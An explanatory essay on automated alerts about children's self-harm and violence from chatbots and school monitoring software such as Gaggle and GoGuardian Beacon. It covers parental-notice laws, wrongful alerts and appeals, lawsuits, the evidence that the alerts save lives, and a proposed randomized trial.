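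The committee also called for online counseling services to be open to children without parental consent. Similarly, according to Recital 38, an explanatory passage in the EU's GDPR, a parent's consent should not be necessary for preventive or counseling services offered directly to a child. This clearly fits a children's crisis chat, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot that a child happens to use for support. The recital concerns consent to the use of data, so it does not by itself forbid a service from alerting a parent.

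Laws on minors' consent to care go further and can let a child start treatment without telling a parent. In Washington State, anyone aged 13 or older can consent to outpatient mental health treatment. In England, a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough, a test known as Gillick competence after a 1985 court case. In California, children aged 12 or older can consent to counseling if they are mature enough. The counselor must involve a parent unless, after consulting the child, the counselor judges that inappropriate.

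California's chatbot law is less flexible. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, and companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The bill's June version applied to linked accounts, set a 12-hour limit and required companies to tell children that a parent might be notified. The committee's summary mentions no exception for an abusive parent. So a 14-year-old who confides in a chatbot may not get the professional judgment that a counselor would provide about whether to involve her father.

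The June version also defined the harms that required an alert as those caused by using the chatbot. A father's violence would not fit that definition, but his daughter's suicidal messages might still lead to an alert to him. Lecher notes that companies could be liable for failing to act. A company that fears being sued for not sending an alert may send one even when a reviewer has doubts about the parent.

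### Washington's dispute over parental notice

In 2024, Washington's legislature passed a conservative-backed initiative that gave parents of public school students several rights, including access to classroom materials and medical records. Lawmakers rewrote it a year later. Democrats argued that vulnerable children needed more protection, while Republicans objected that the changes undermined the initiative. One change gave schools 45 days instead of ten to provide a child's records, according to *Judge rejects lawsuit against rewrite of Washington parental rights law* (Goldstein-Street, 2026). In May 2026, a judge ruled for the state in a lawsuit that parents and school board members had brought against the rewrite.

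Much of the argument concerned transgender students. A model policy from the state's school directors' association tells employees to ask students how to refer to them when speaking to their parents, because revealing a transition could be "very dangerous". The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the 2025 law had led to policies that stopped staff from informing parents. A lawyer for the state replied that the law did not require schools to keep secrets from parents.

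Voters then considered Initiative 26-001, which would have reversed the 2025 changes. KIRO 7's *What is Initiative-001 on your ballot?* (2026) explained that it would expand parents' access to student records and add requirements to notify them about certain topics. Parents would also have regained the right to be notified when their child received mental health services. Let's Go Washington, the group behind the initiative, argued that parents should know if their child asks school staff to use a different name or pronouns. The ACLU of Washington argued that the measure would have disrupted students' relationships with the counselors they rely on. Young-Flynn (2026) argued in *WA initiatives saw mixed results, while progress prevailed nationwide* that the initiative would have removed safeguards for children experiencing abuse.

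Two days after the November election, 53% of the votes counted were against the initiative and just over 47% were for it, according to KIRO 7's *WA midterm elections 2026* (2026). The result is only a rough guide to voters' views on mental health notices, because the measure also covered pronouns, sex education and school records. It did not cover automated alerts. When Gaggle flags a student in Vancouver, Washington, someone at the school still has to decide whether to call home, and may know much more about the student's parents than a reviewer at a chatbot company would.

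## Correcting a wrong alert

Suppose the 14-year-old wrote "i can't go on like this" about chemistry, but a reviewer took it for despair. Before the alert goes out, a second reviewer can override the first without anyone outside the company knowing. Once her mother has read the alert, the decision can only be appealed. An appeal may show that the girl was doing homework, but by then her mother will have spent a night in fear and the girl will have had to explain herself.

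How much an appeal can repair depends on what adults did with the alert. A school can correct a file, or restore a photograph if it kept a copy, but no one can undo a week of missed classes or a night in a cell.

### Notice and evidence

A child can't contest an alert she doesn't know about, so she and her parents need a notice that gives the reason for the alert, lists who received it and explains how to object. The notice must reach her through a channel she can still use, which rules out an account the company has just closed.

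A teenager also needs evidence that the alert was wrong. If she uses ChatGPT, she still has the conversation and can show her mother the half-balanced equation above the alarming line. This may be the fastest way to correct the alert, but her mother has to be willing to look, and it may expose whatever else is in the chat.

A student can't do even that if her school has deleted the file and she has no backup, as photography students in Lawrence, Kansas, discovered. Students suing the district allege that Gaggle also deleted artwork and drafts of student journalism, according to a summary by the law firm AALRR. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes two students who were accused of uploading child pornography for a photography assignment, although everyone in the pictures was fully clothed.

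A school has good reason to remove a suspected illegal image from a student's account. But it could lock the file instead of destroying it, let a trained official open it if the student appeals, and return it if the suspicion was wrong. The school should keep the locked copy for at least as long as the student has the right to appeal.

### Google and the photographs for a doctor

An appeal needs a reviewer who did not make the first decision and will consider new evidence. In 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on two fathers who had photographed their toddlers' genitals for medical reasons. Google's software flagged the pictures as child sexual abuse material, human moderators agreed, and Google closed the accounts. The police investigated one father for nearly ten months and concluded that no crime had occurred, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month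 probe into innocent father*. Google still did not restore his account, which held more than a decade of emails, contacts and family pictures, along with his phone plan.

The moderators could see the image but not the reason for it. A second reviewer who sees only the same image will probably reach the same conclusion. The father needed someone who would consider a doctor's note or a letter from the police, just as the girl needs someone who will look at her chemistry worksheet.

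Google said at the time that its reviewers consulted pediatricians and that it would reinstate an account after an error, Gizmodo reported. Neither father ever got his account back, according to an update from Hill in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. A mother in Colorado recovered hers after four months, but only because The Times had told Google about her case. Under the deletion schedule Google described, her data should have been deleted by then.

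Google now says that a person reviews all newly identified abuse material before the company acts, and that it may respond with a warning or a partial restriction instead of closing the account. It considers up to two appeals, and the user can add information to the second. The chance to add information might have helped the fathers more than human review, since people had already reviewed their photographs. Google does not promise that a different person will decide the second appeal, and it sets no deadline. Google's *Your account is disabled* adds that a user accused of child exploitation may be unable to download any data in the meantime.

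### Merrill v. Marana

An appeal can take so long that it succeeds only after the punishment is over. Before school one morning in October 2024, a sophomore at Marana High School in Arizona was at home drafting an email to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed a few jokes and read them aloud to his mother. In the last one, he threatened to "shoot up da skool" unless he got a better grade. She told him to delete it, and he did, but Gaggle had already captured the draft. The principal phoned within the hour.

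The school had reason to call because a month earlier a 14-year-old had killed four people at a high school in Georgia, and hoax threats had followed around the country. But the boy's mother, who had been with him as he typed, explained that he was joking. According to the family's lawsuit, the principal still suspended him for ten days without speaking to him first. The Supreme Court held in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) that a school must normally tell a student the evidence and hear his side before even a short suspension.

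Arizona Agenda's *Keyboard crime and punishment* reports that the district approved a 45-day suspension after a hearing. The family alleges that the hearing officer questioned the boy for less than a minute and that they had no chance to cross-examine the principal. After weeks of appeals, the district cut the suspension to nine days, but the boy had already served 11. The reduction also prevented any further appeal, because suspensions of less than ten days can't go to the school board.

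The boy won most of his appeal but still missed two more days of school than his final penalty required. His record still shows a suspension for "threatening and intimidating", which colleges may see. A school could avoid the extra missed days by pausing a punishment during an appeal unless it believes the student is dangerous. By the family's account, Marana High did not act as if he was dangerous, since it never locked down and it let him come in to take a college-preparation exam.

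His parents want a federal court to have the disciplinary records erased. They argue that the district violated his rights to free speech and due process. The district declined to discuss the case with FOX 10 Phoenix, so most of the details come from the family.

The free-speech claim depends largely on whether the boy's speech legally counts as on campus. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court gave schools less power over what students say off campus. The federal appeals court that covers Arizona allows schools to punish such speech only if it has a sufficient connection to the school and poses a credible threat of violence. The district argues that a student who uses a school laptop or account is on campus wherever he is.

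The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, supports the family. In its *Amicus Curiae Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), EFF warns that the district's rule would leave students no time of day free from school discipline and would be hardest on those whose families can't afford another laptop. The rule also has an odd result here, because the boy showed the joke only to his mother, and the school learned of it only through the monitoring software.

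The district's motion to dismiss the case was pending when EFF filed its brief in October 2025. Dunn wrote on September 2, 2026 that the case was still before the trial court. By then, almost two years had passed since the boy deleted the draft.

### Every copy of the mistake

Even if the court orders the school to erase its records, other copies may survive. Gaggle may keep its own record of the incident, the principal received a screenshot, and a police officer assigned to the school joined the call to the boy's mother. The cancelled alert in Baltimore County showed that a correction is of little use unless it reaches every recipient, so the sender needs a list of them. In the European Union, Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organization that corrects or erases personal data to tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

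A correction should explain the mistake without quoting the child. "We misread a message about homework" does this, whereas "Please disregard our alert" could leave a mother wondering what the company knows. The company should not add that her daughter is safe, because it has established only what one message meant.

American schools have a weaker duty. Under FERPA, the federal law on education records, a parent can ask a school to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, the parent can have a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome. A parent who loses the hearing can add a statement that the school must keep with the record. A parent can use this procedure to correct a record that says a student sent a threat when he only drafted one, but not to reopen the decision to suspend him.

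Deleting the record of a wrong alert too early can also hurt the family, because the record is evidence that the school or company made a mistake. The school should offer the family a copy before deleting the record, and keep the original until any appeal or lawsuit is over. A company that wants to learn from the case can keep the text without the child's name.

### When parent and child disagree

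Under FERPA, parents have the right to seek a correction until the student turns 18 or enters college. That works when parent and student agree about the alert. But a 16-year-old may insist that an alert was wrong while her father believes it, or a father may call an alert about violence at home a misunderstanding while his daughter stands by what she wrote.

A better rule would let either the girl or her father appeal and prevent either from withdrawing the other's appeal. A parent should not be able to have a child's report of abuse deleted over the child's objection, or use an appeal to read the child's messages. The person deciding the appeal can examine the conversation, speak to the girl alone and tell her father only the result.

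The child's word can't settle the matter either, because a teenager in danger may contest a correct alert to be left alone. In the base-rate example, reviewers sent 43 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones each week. If 25 of the safe teenagers and ten of those in danger appeal, 29% of the appeals come from teenagers in danger. A company that accepted every appeal would tell the parents of those ten that there was nothing to worry about. The decision-maker should therefore rule only on whether the message was misread, and someone who can talk to the girl should find out whether she is all right.

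### What the Lawrence students have won

The students in Lawrence tried to settle their complaints before they sued. Administrators agreed to exempt student journalists from Gaggle, but the students allege that the district never honored the exemption. Their lawyer demanded in May 2024 that the district stop using the software. The district refused, and the school board renewed the contract that July, according to the student newspaper, The Budget (2025). When a father asked to opt his son out of the monitoring, officials told him that was not possible.

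The district argued that the lawsuit should be dismissed, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. According to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*, the district did not mention that it had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, until reporters asked. The board had not voted on the change, because the product cost too little to require a vote.

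In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district's change of vendor did not end the case, since the district had not "ceased or altered" the conduct the students were challenging. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that the students' First Amendment (free speech) and Fourth Amendment (unreasonable searches) claims against the district will continue. The judge dropped the school board and two administrators as defendants. She also dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring because the district no longer monitors them, so students can lose the chance to obtain such an order by graduating before the case is decided.

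The students' clearest victory so far is over public records. In October 2025 they requested records about the new software, including the contracts and what happened to the data Gaggle held. The district at one point estimated that processing the requests would cost almost $13,000. Judge Vratil found in April that the district had violated the state's open-records law, and in June that it had not acted in good faith. She called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. In July she ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 toward the students' legal costs.

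That award does not establish whether the monitoring was legal. The court has not ruled on the merits of the constitutional claims, which await the trial in January 2027. But the dispute over records shows how much work it can take to learn what a monitoring system did, and a family with one deleted photograph is unlikely to find lawyers to do that work.

### The appeals that companies offer

| Decision | How to contest it | Published time limit |
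|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT treats an adult as a teenager | Selfie or government ID | Up to an hour after verification |
| OpenAI deactivates an account | Link in the notice, or an online form | None |
| Google disables an account over suspected child exploitation | Up to two appeals | None |
| An online platform in the EU removes a post or suspends an account | Complaint under the Digital Services Act | "Timely", with no number of days |
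| ChatGPT alerts a parent about a teenager | OpenAI describes no appeal | None |

The simplest correction process is for adults whom ChatGPT has mistaken for teenagers. The software estimates age from signs such as the topics a person discusses and the times of day they use it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a user whom the software moves into the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. The account stays active in the meantime. Persona, an outside company, checks a selfie or an ID and deletes it within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) objects that users must hand over more personal information to correct the software's mistake.

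This appeal is fast because a document can prove someone's age, while a girl who was joking has no document to prove it. An adult in the teen version has also lost only some features, which OpenAI can restore.

The opposite mistake is harder for a parent to correct. If OpenAI wrongly concludes that a linked teenager is 18, parental controls and alerts stop. OpenAI notifies both the parent and the teenager, but the teenager is the one who can verify her age. The parent may be able to send a new invitation to link, which the teenager can decline.

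OpenAI asks users appealing a deactivation for their account details and any relevant context, and promises to respond "as promptly as possible". If it has told a parent that it deactivated their teenager's account over violence, it does not promise to tell the parent when an appeal succeeds. A 15-year-old could get his account back while his father still believes the accusation.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a complete appeal. After an online platform removes a user's content or suspends an account for breaking the law or the platform's rules, the user has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which can't be made by software alone. The platform must explain the outcome, reverse a mistake without undue delay and tell the user about independent dispute bodies.

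A teenager in Spain could use the complaint procedure in Article 20 of the Digital Services Act if Instagram removed her post. The procedure probably would not cover an alert to her mother, because an alert doesn't remove content or suspend an account. A private chat with a chatbot may also fall outside Article 20, which applies to services that spread users' content to the public. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest solely automated decisions, so it is of little use if a human reviewer really judged the conversation.

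A mistaken alert is where an error exposes a teenager most. On its help page for parental controls, OpenAI invites parents with questions about an alert to contact support, but it describes no way for the teenager to contest an alert or have a correction sent. OpenAI could easily add one by putting a notice in her account with a button that says "You misread this". A reviewer who had not handled the flag would then read the conversation and her explanation, and write to her parents within a day or two if the alert was wrong.

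### Using the mistakes

Each successful appeal also gives the company a labeled example of a false alarm. But the number of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy. If families contest only five of the 50 wrong alerts in the base-rate example, the company might conclude that 88 of its 93 alerts were right, a precision of 95%, when the true figure is 46%. For a better estimate, the company would have to ask a random sample of families whether their alerts were right. With answers about 190 alerts, it could estimate precision to within about seven percentage points, provided the families knew the truth and would share it.

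Families appeal alerts they received, but hardly anyone appeals because an alert never came. A company that retrained its classifier on appeals alone would therefore train it to flag less, and could miss more children in danger without noticing. It also needs to train the classifier on missed cases, which it can find by sampling conversations that nobody flagged.

The right fix depends on where the mistake occurred. If the software flags a clothed student as nude, the classifier needs better examples. If the chemistry problem was on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer needs more time or training. In Marana, the software flagged words about a school shooting, which is what the district paid for. Retraining the classifier would not have changed what the principal did after hearing the mother's explanation.

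## Do alerts make children safer?

An accurate alert can still leave a child no safer, because her safety also depends on how her parents respond. If the 14-year-old really is thinking of suicide, her mother might sit up with her and phone a doctor in the morning, or might take away the girl's laptop and go back to bed.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the effect of alerts can depend on the adults who respond. Suppose half of the monitored students who would otherwise die by suicide type something revealing on a school account. The software flags 90% of them, reviewers pass on 95% of those flags, adults reach 80% of the students in time, and their help saves half of the students they reach. Multiplying these shares shows that alerts would prevent about 17% of the deaths. If the software flagged every student who typed something revealing, that figure would rise only to 19%, but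 if help saved three-quarters of the students reached, it would rise to 26%.

Schools often struggle with this last step. In a RAND survey, about 40% of principals said it was hard to ensure that students got appropriate care. The survey did not cover the quality of that care, according to Education Week (2025). Training may not be enough to solve the problem. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* describes a program that made staff and students more confident about responding to a suicidal crisis but no better at referring a suicidal student to a professional.

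### The GoGuardian Beacon study

The most favorable evidence comes from a 2025 preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compared youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 counties without it. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

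Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change over time. If *B* is the rate in the Beacon counties and *C* the rate in the others, then

estimated effect = (*B* after − *B* before) − (*C* after − *C* before).

Suppose both groups start at 8 deaths per 100,000 young people. The rate then rises to 10 in the comparison counties and falls to 7.36 in the Beacon counties. The estimated effect is −0.64 − 2 = −2.64 deaths per 100,000, a reduction equal to 26.4% of the comparison counties' new rate.

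The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups and any shock that affects both equally, but not other changes that occurred only in the Beacon counties. The estimate is right only if rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Beacon. Their similar rates before the pandemic are a good sign, but those data cover only two years, 2018 and 2019.

### Is a 26% effect plausible?

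Beacon can help only the students it monitors. If it covers a share *m* of a county's young people and lowers their suicide rate by a share *e*, the county's rate falls by *m* × *e*. A 26.4% fall requires *e* to be 26.4% if everyone is covered and 53% if half are. If only a quarter are covered, even preventing every suicide among them would not produce a 26.4% fall. The study's abstract does not give the coverage. Youth suicide statistics often include people up to 24, many of whom have left school.

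If Beacon covered half of a county's young people and had the invented 17% effect, the county's rate would fall by less than 9%. The real effect could be larger, since teenage suicides sometimes come in clusters and preventing one may prevent others. Even so, Beacon seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

Another concern is that the number of suicides in any one county is small. The suicide rate among Americans aged 18 to 27 was 16.4 per 100,000 in 2024, according to Axios' *Young adult suicide rates are rising almost nationwide* (2025). The rate is lower at school age. Even at 16.4, a county with 10,000 young people would average fewer than two deaths a year, and a single death would change its rate by 10 per 100,000.

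Combining 65 counties helps, but how much depends on how many young people live in them. At 10 deaths per 100,000 a year, a million young people would have about 200 deaths in two years. A 26.4% reduction would mean 53 fewer deaths, which is unlikely to be luck. With 100,000 young people, it would mean about five fewer, which could easily be luck. The result is statistically significant, which is evidence against chance, but an average that weights every county equally can still depend heavily on a few small ones.

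### Why the Beacon counties might differ

Beacon was not assigned to counties at random. A district that pays for suicide monitoring may also hire counselors or train teachers, and those efforts could lower the rate on their own. Counting only "sustained" use is another problem because it leaves districts that dropped Beacon after a bad year out of the Beacon group.

The pandemic makes the comparison harder. Hansen, Sabia and Schaller found that youth suicide rates historically fell in summer and rose earlier in counties where school started in August, but that this pattern changed when COVID-19 arrived. Counties that reopened their schools at different times could therefore have had different suicide rates for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Gun laws may also affect the comparison. *Firearm Law Combinations Linked to Fewer County Suicides* (Shaw, 2026) reports on a study that linked five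 state laws to lower county rates of firearm suicide.

Some comparison counties may have used Beacon or a competitor, which could have made Beacon look less effective than it is. In January 2020 GoGuardian offered a free version of Beacon to all customers of its web filter. Bark, a competitor, had free tools that covered more than five million children in over 2,600 districts, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*.

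The researchers could test some of these explanations with existing data. If suicides among 50-year-olds also fell in the Beacon counties, something other than school monitoring probably contributed to the decline. If Beacon helps, the decline should also be larger where it covers more students. The Miami Herald reported a similar pattern in a 2026 study of the national 988 crisis line. After the line launched, youth suicides fell 11% below projections, and they fell most sharply in states with more answered calls.

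The authors' ties to GoGuardian also matter but are unclear. When GoGuardian (2025) announced the results that May, its footnote began "We analyzed", which could mean its staff took part. But the abstract uses the same words, so the company may have copied them. A peer-reviewed version should disclose who employed and paid the authors and who chose the 65 counties, but none appears to have been published.

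According to the preprint's abstract, "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian repeated that caution in its May announcement. By September 2025, it was listing the result under Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

### Counting lives saved

GoGuardian says on its product page that Beacon has prevented physical harm to an estimated 18,623 students since March 2020. According to a footnote to the September press release, 18,623 is the number of students at risk of harm whom Beacon had alerted schools to by July 2024.

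That figure counts the students schools heard about, but it does not show how many were in danger or what anyone did for them. According to GoGuardian's documentation, school staff decide whether an alert needs a response. If one in ten of the students would otherwise have come to harm and the response worked half the time, alerts prevented harm to about 930 of them. If one in a hundred would have come to harm, with the same success rate, the number is about 93. The count also leaves out students who came to harm despite an alert, or without one.

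Other companies make similar claims. Bark, for example, says it has "prevented" 16 school shootings. In *Digital Dystopia*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Marlow, Greytak and colleagues (2023) object that nobody can verify this.

A detailed account of one case can be better evidence than a large count. Tracy Clements, then director of counseling in Neosho, Missouri, was skeptical of Beacon until it alerted her that a student had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. In The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, Clements says that when she couldn't reach the parents, she went to the house herself. Pills and a glass of water were on a table in the kitchen. The alert may well have saved the student, but only because Clements went to the home.

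Neosho averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon in 2020, then had none for four years. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of four years without a suicide would have been about 1 in 3,000. So the risk probably fell, but Beacon was not the only change. Clements had started a community mental health task force before the district adopted Beacon, and does not give the software full credit. Across Missouri, the share of high school students who said they had seriously considered suicide also fell, from 22% in 2021 to 11.7% in 2024. In addition, GoGuardian could choose Neosho as an example from thousands of client districts, some of which would have had a similar run by luck.

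WHYY describes a Gaggle alert in Grand Rapids, Michigan, that some people think may have prevented a school shooting. The same district said that Gaggle had also sent it thousands of false alerts.

### What independent reviewers have found

Reviewers outside the industry mostly report that nobody has done the necessary research. In July 2025 O'Daffer and colleagues found little research on whether school monitoring improves students' lives, and an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times that year reached the same conclusion. Newsday's version of the story states that no independent study has shown that the technology measurably lowers student suicide rates or reduces violence. In January 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* called the technology promising but said there was too little data to know how well it identifies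 students at risk.

Researchers writing in Time in 2024 pointed out that no study had followed flagged students to learn whether they were at risk, or looked for at-risk students whom the software had missed. They added that nobody had systematically recorded how schools and police responded, or whether the students got care. RAND researchers were somewhat more favorable in a 2023 report, calling monitoring a potentially useful way to prevent suicide, according to K-12 Dive.

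GoGuardian (2023) announced that Beacon had achieved Level IV, the lowest of the four evidence levels under the federal Every Student Succeeds Act. Level IV requires a reasoned explanation of why a product should work and an effort to study it, but no proof that it does.

### Harm after an alert

A teacher told the researchers in Time that a school had suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of sending the student to a counselor. The researchers also found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the police on weekends and holidays, when no staff are available to read them. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems defends the software in Fortune (2025) as a way for understaffed schools to "be proactive rather than punitive". Some schools probably do use it that way, but a company that sells alerts cannot ensure that they do.

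Involuntary examination is among the most serious results an alert can have. Polk County, Florida, counted 72 such examinations after Gaggle alerts but has not reported how the students fared. An examination may lead to a child's first real treatment, but it may also make her hide her thoughts next time, since adolescents give fear of being hospitalized as one reason for not disclosing such thoughts.

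Surveys suggest that the harms fall unevenly. The Pitch reports results from a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the digital-rights group:

| Students' answers | Group at greater risk | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Got in trouble for how they responded to staff after a flag | 33% of students with a disability plan | 27% of students without one |
| Got in trouble over flagged activity, or know someone who did | 55% of LGBTQ students | 41% of other students |
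| Say content associated with students of color is more likely to be blocked or filtered | 42% of Black and 33% of Hispanic students | 28% of white students |

In the same survey, 18% of LGBTQ students said the software had outed them or someone they knew. An earlier CDT survey put the figure at 29%. Both figures include students who only knew someone who had been outed, so they don't measure the share of students outed. In a school with 500 LGBTQ students, for example, a single outing would produce the 18% figure if 90 students reported it. Even one case can be serious if the student's family is hostile.

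Lost trust is harder to measure. Half of the students in a 2022 CDT report said they held back their true thoughts online because they knew about the monitoring. In a national survey of 502 students aged 14 to 18, Marlow and colleagues found that 24% worried about surveillance limiting the resources they could use online. Students in the study's focus groups avoided telling teachers about abuse or mental health problems. Yet 40% of those surveyed said surveillance made them feel safe, and only 7% said it made them feel unsafe. The survey covered school surveillance in general, including cameras, so the answers only roughly indicate how students feel about software that reads messages.

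Alerts also use money that schools could spend on help for students. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Vancouver, Washington, agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three years, about the cost of one extra counselor. A counselor there valued the alerts because families often do not know that their child is struggling. A trial could test whether the district would have reached more of those children by hiring another counselor.

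### A trial that schools could run

Suppose 60 high schools with 1,000 students each agree to adopt monitoring software. None uses it in the first semester. A lottery then chooses 12 schools to start, and 12 more join each semester until all have it. Researchers compare schools that have the software with schools still waiting in the same semester, so a statewide change affects both groups. A district's motivation cannot explain the result because the lottery sets the order.

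The trial cannot use deaths as its main measure. At 10 suicides per 100,000 students a year, the expected number across the 60 schools is six. Detecting a 20% reduction with reasonable confidence would take about 3.5 million student-years in each group. The researchers could instead measure hospital treatment for self-harm, as the Colorado child-protection trial measured injuries. They could also measure whether students with suicidal thoughts received professional help within a month. They should register these outcomes in advance and publish whatever they find.

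A confidential survey, given in every school each semester, would identify students in danger whether or not the software had flagged them. When a student reports thoughts of self-harm or suicide, or goes to a hospital, researchers can check whether an alert had gone out and count the missed cases. They would also need a safety plan for the survey itself. In *Safeguarding in adolescent mental health research*, 24% of pupils at the first two schools reported recent thoughts of self-harm or suicide, and the research team had to strengthen its procedures. At that rate, a school of 1,000 would have 240 pupils to follow up.

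For each alert, the school would record when the student wrote the message, when a reviewer read it, when an adult first spoke to the student and when any treatment began. *A Digital Mental Health Solution to Improve Social, Emotional, and Learning Skills* describes a planned school study in which clinicians check the software's flags and the school hears within about 30 minutes.

The trial must count harms just as carefully: police visits, involuntary examinations, suspensions, wrong alerts and the outing of students. It should also track how many students visit a counselor on their own, because a fall after monitoring begins would suggest students had become afraid to talk. Researchers should report these results separately for disabled, minority and LGBTQ students, although 60 schools may be too few to measure small differences.

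*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a framework for ethics committees, includes an example of software that predicts suicide risk in high schools. Counselors can override its output, which stays out of student records and cannot lead to discipline. A school trial could adopt the same limits to prevent some harms from the start.

A second lottery could give half of the schools extra counseling hours from the start. If alerts helped only in those schools, districts would know that buying software alone is a poor use of money. If the extra hours helped as much before the software arrived as after, a district might not need the software.

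Making some schools in a trial wait for monitoring is defensible because nobody yet knows whether it does more good than harm, and the waiting schools would keep their usual counselors. Some parents will still object, since the tool might save a life. An independent board could end the trial early if either group was clearly doing worse.

### What companies should publish

Companies need not wait for a trial to publish figures about their own alerts. Even basic facts are hard to establish from outside. O'Daffer and colleagues classified Gaggle as having no human review team, based on its website, although Gaggle describes two reviewers elsewhere. A useful report, perhaps every three months, would include:

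| Figure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Children covered | Monitored or linked accounts, by age group |
| Flags and alerts | Totals by type of danger, including flags that reviewers dismissed |
| Reviewers | Number on duty by hour and language, and the median time spent on each flag |
| Delay | Median and slowest 5%, from the child's message to delivery of the alert |
| Precision | Share of correct alerts in a random sample, with the margin of error |
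| Missed cases | Results from test accounts and samples of unflagged conversations |
| Reversed alerts | Appeals, corrections and the median time to correct a mistake |
| Emergency referrals | Calls to police or ambulances, and how many found a child in danger |
| Withheld messages | Messages to helpers that the software held, and for how long |

The median arrival time can be short even when many alerts arrive late, so the slowest cases should be reported with it. If 60% of alerts arrive within ten minutes and the rest arrive the next morning, the median is still under ten minutes.

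School districts would have to add what happened after an alert, since a company often does not know whether a student saw a counselor or a police officer. A small district should combine several years of data or pool its data with neighboring districts before publishing. In a school of 400, classmates could identify a student from a report of one involuntary examination in March.
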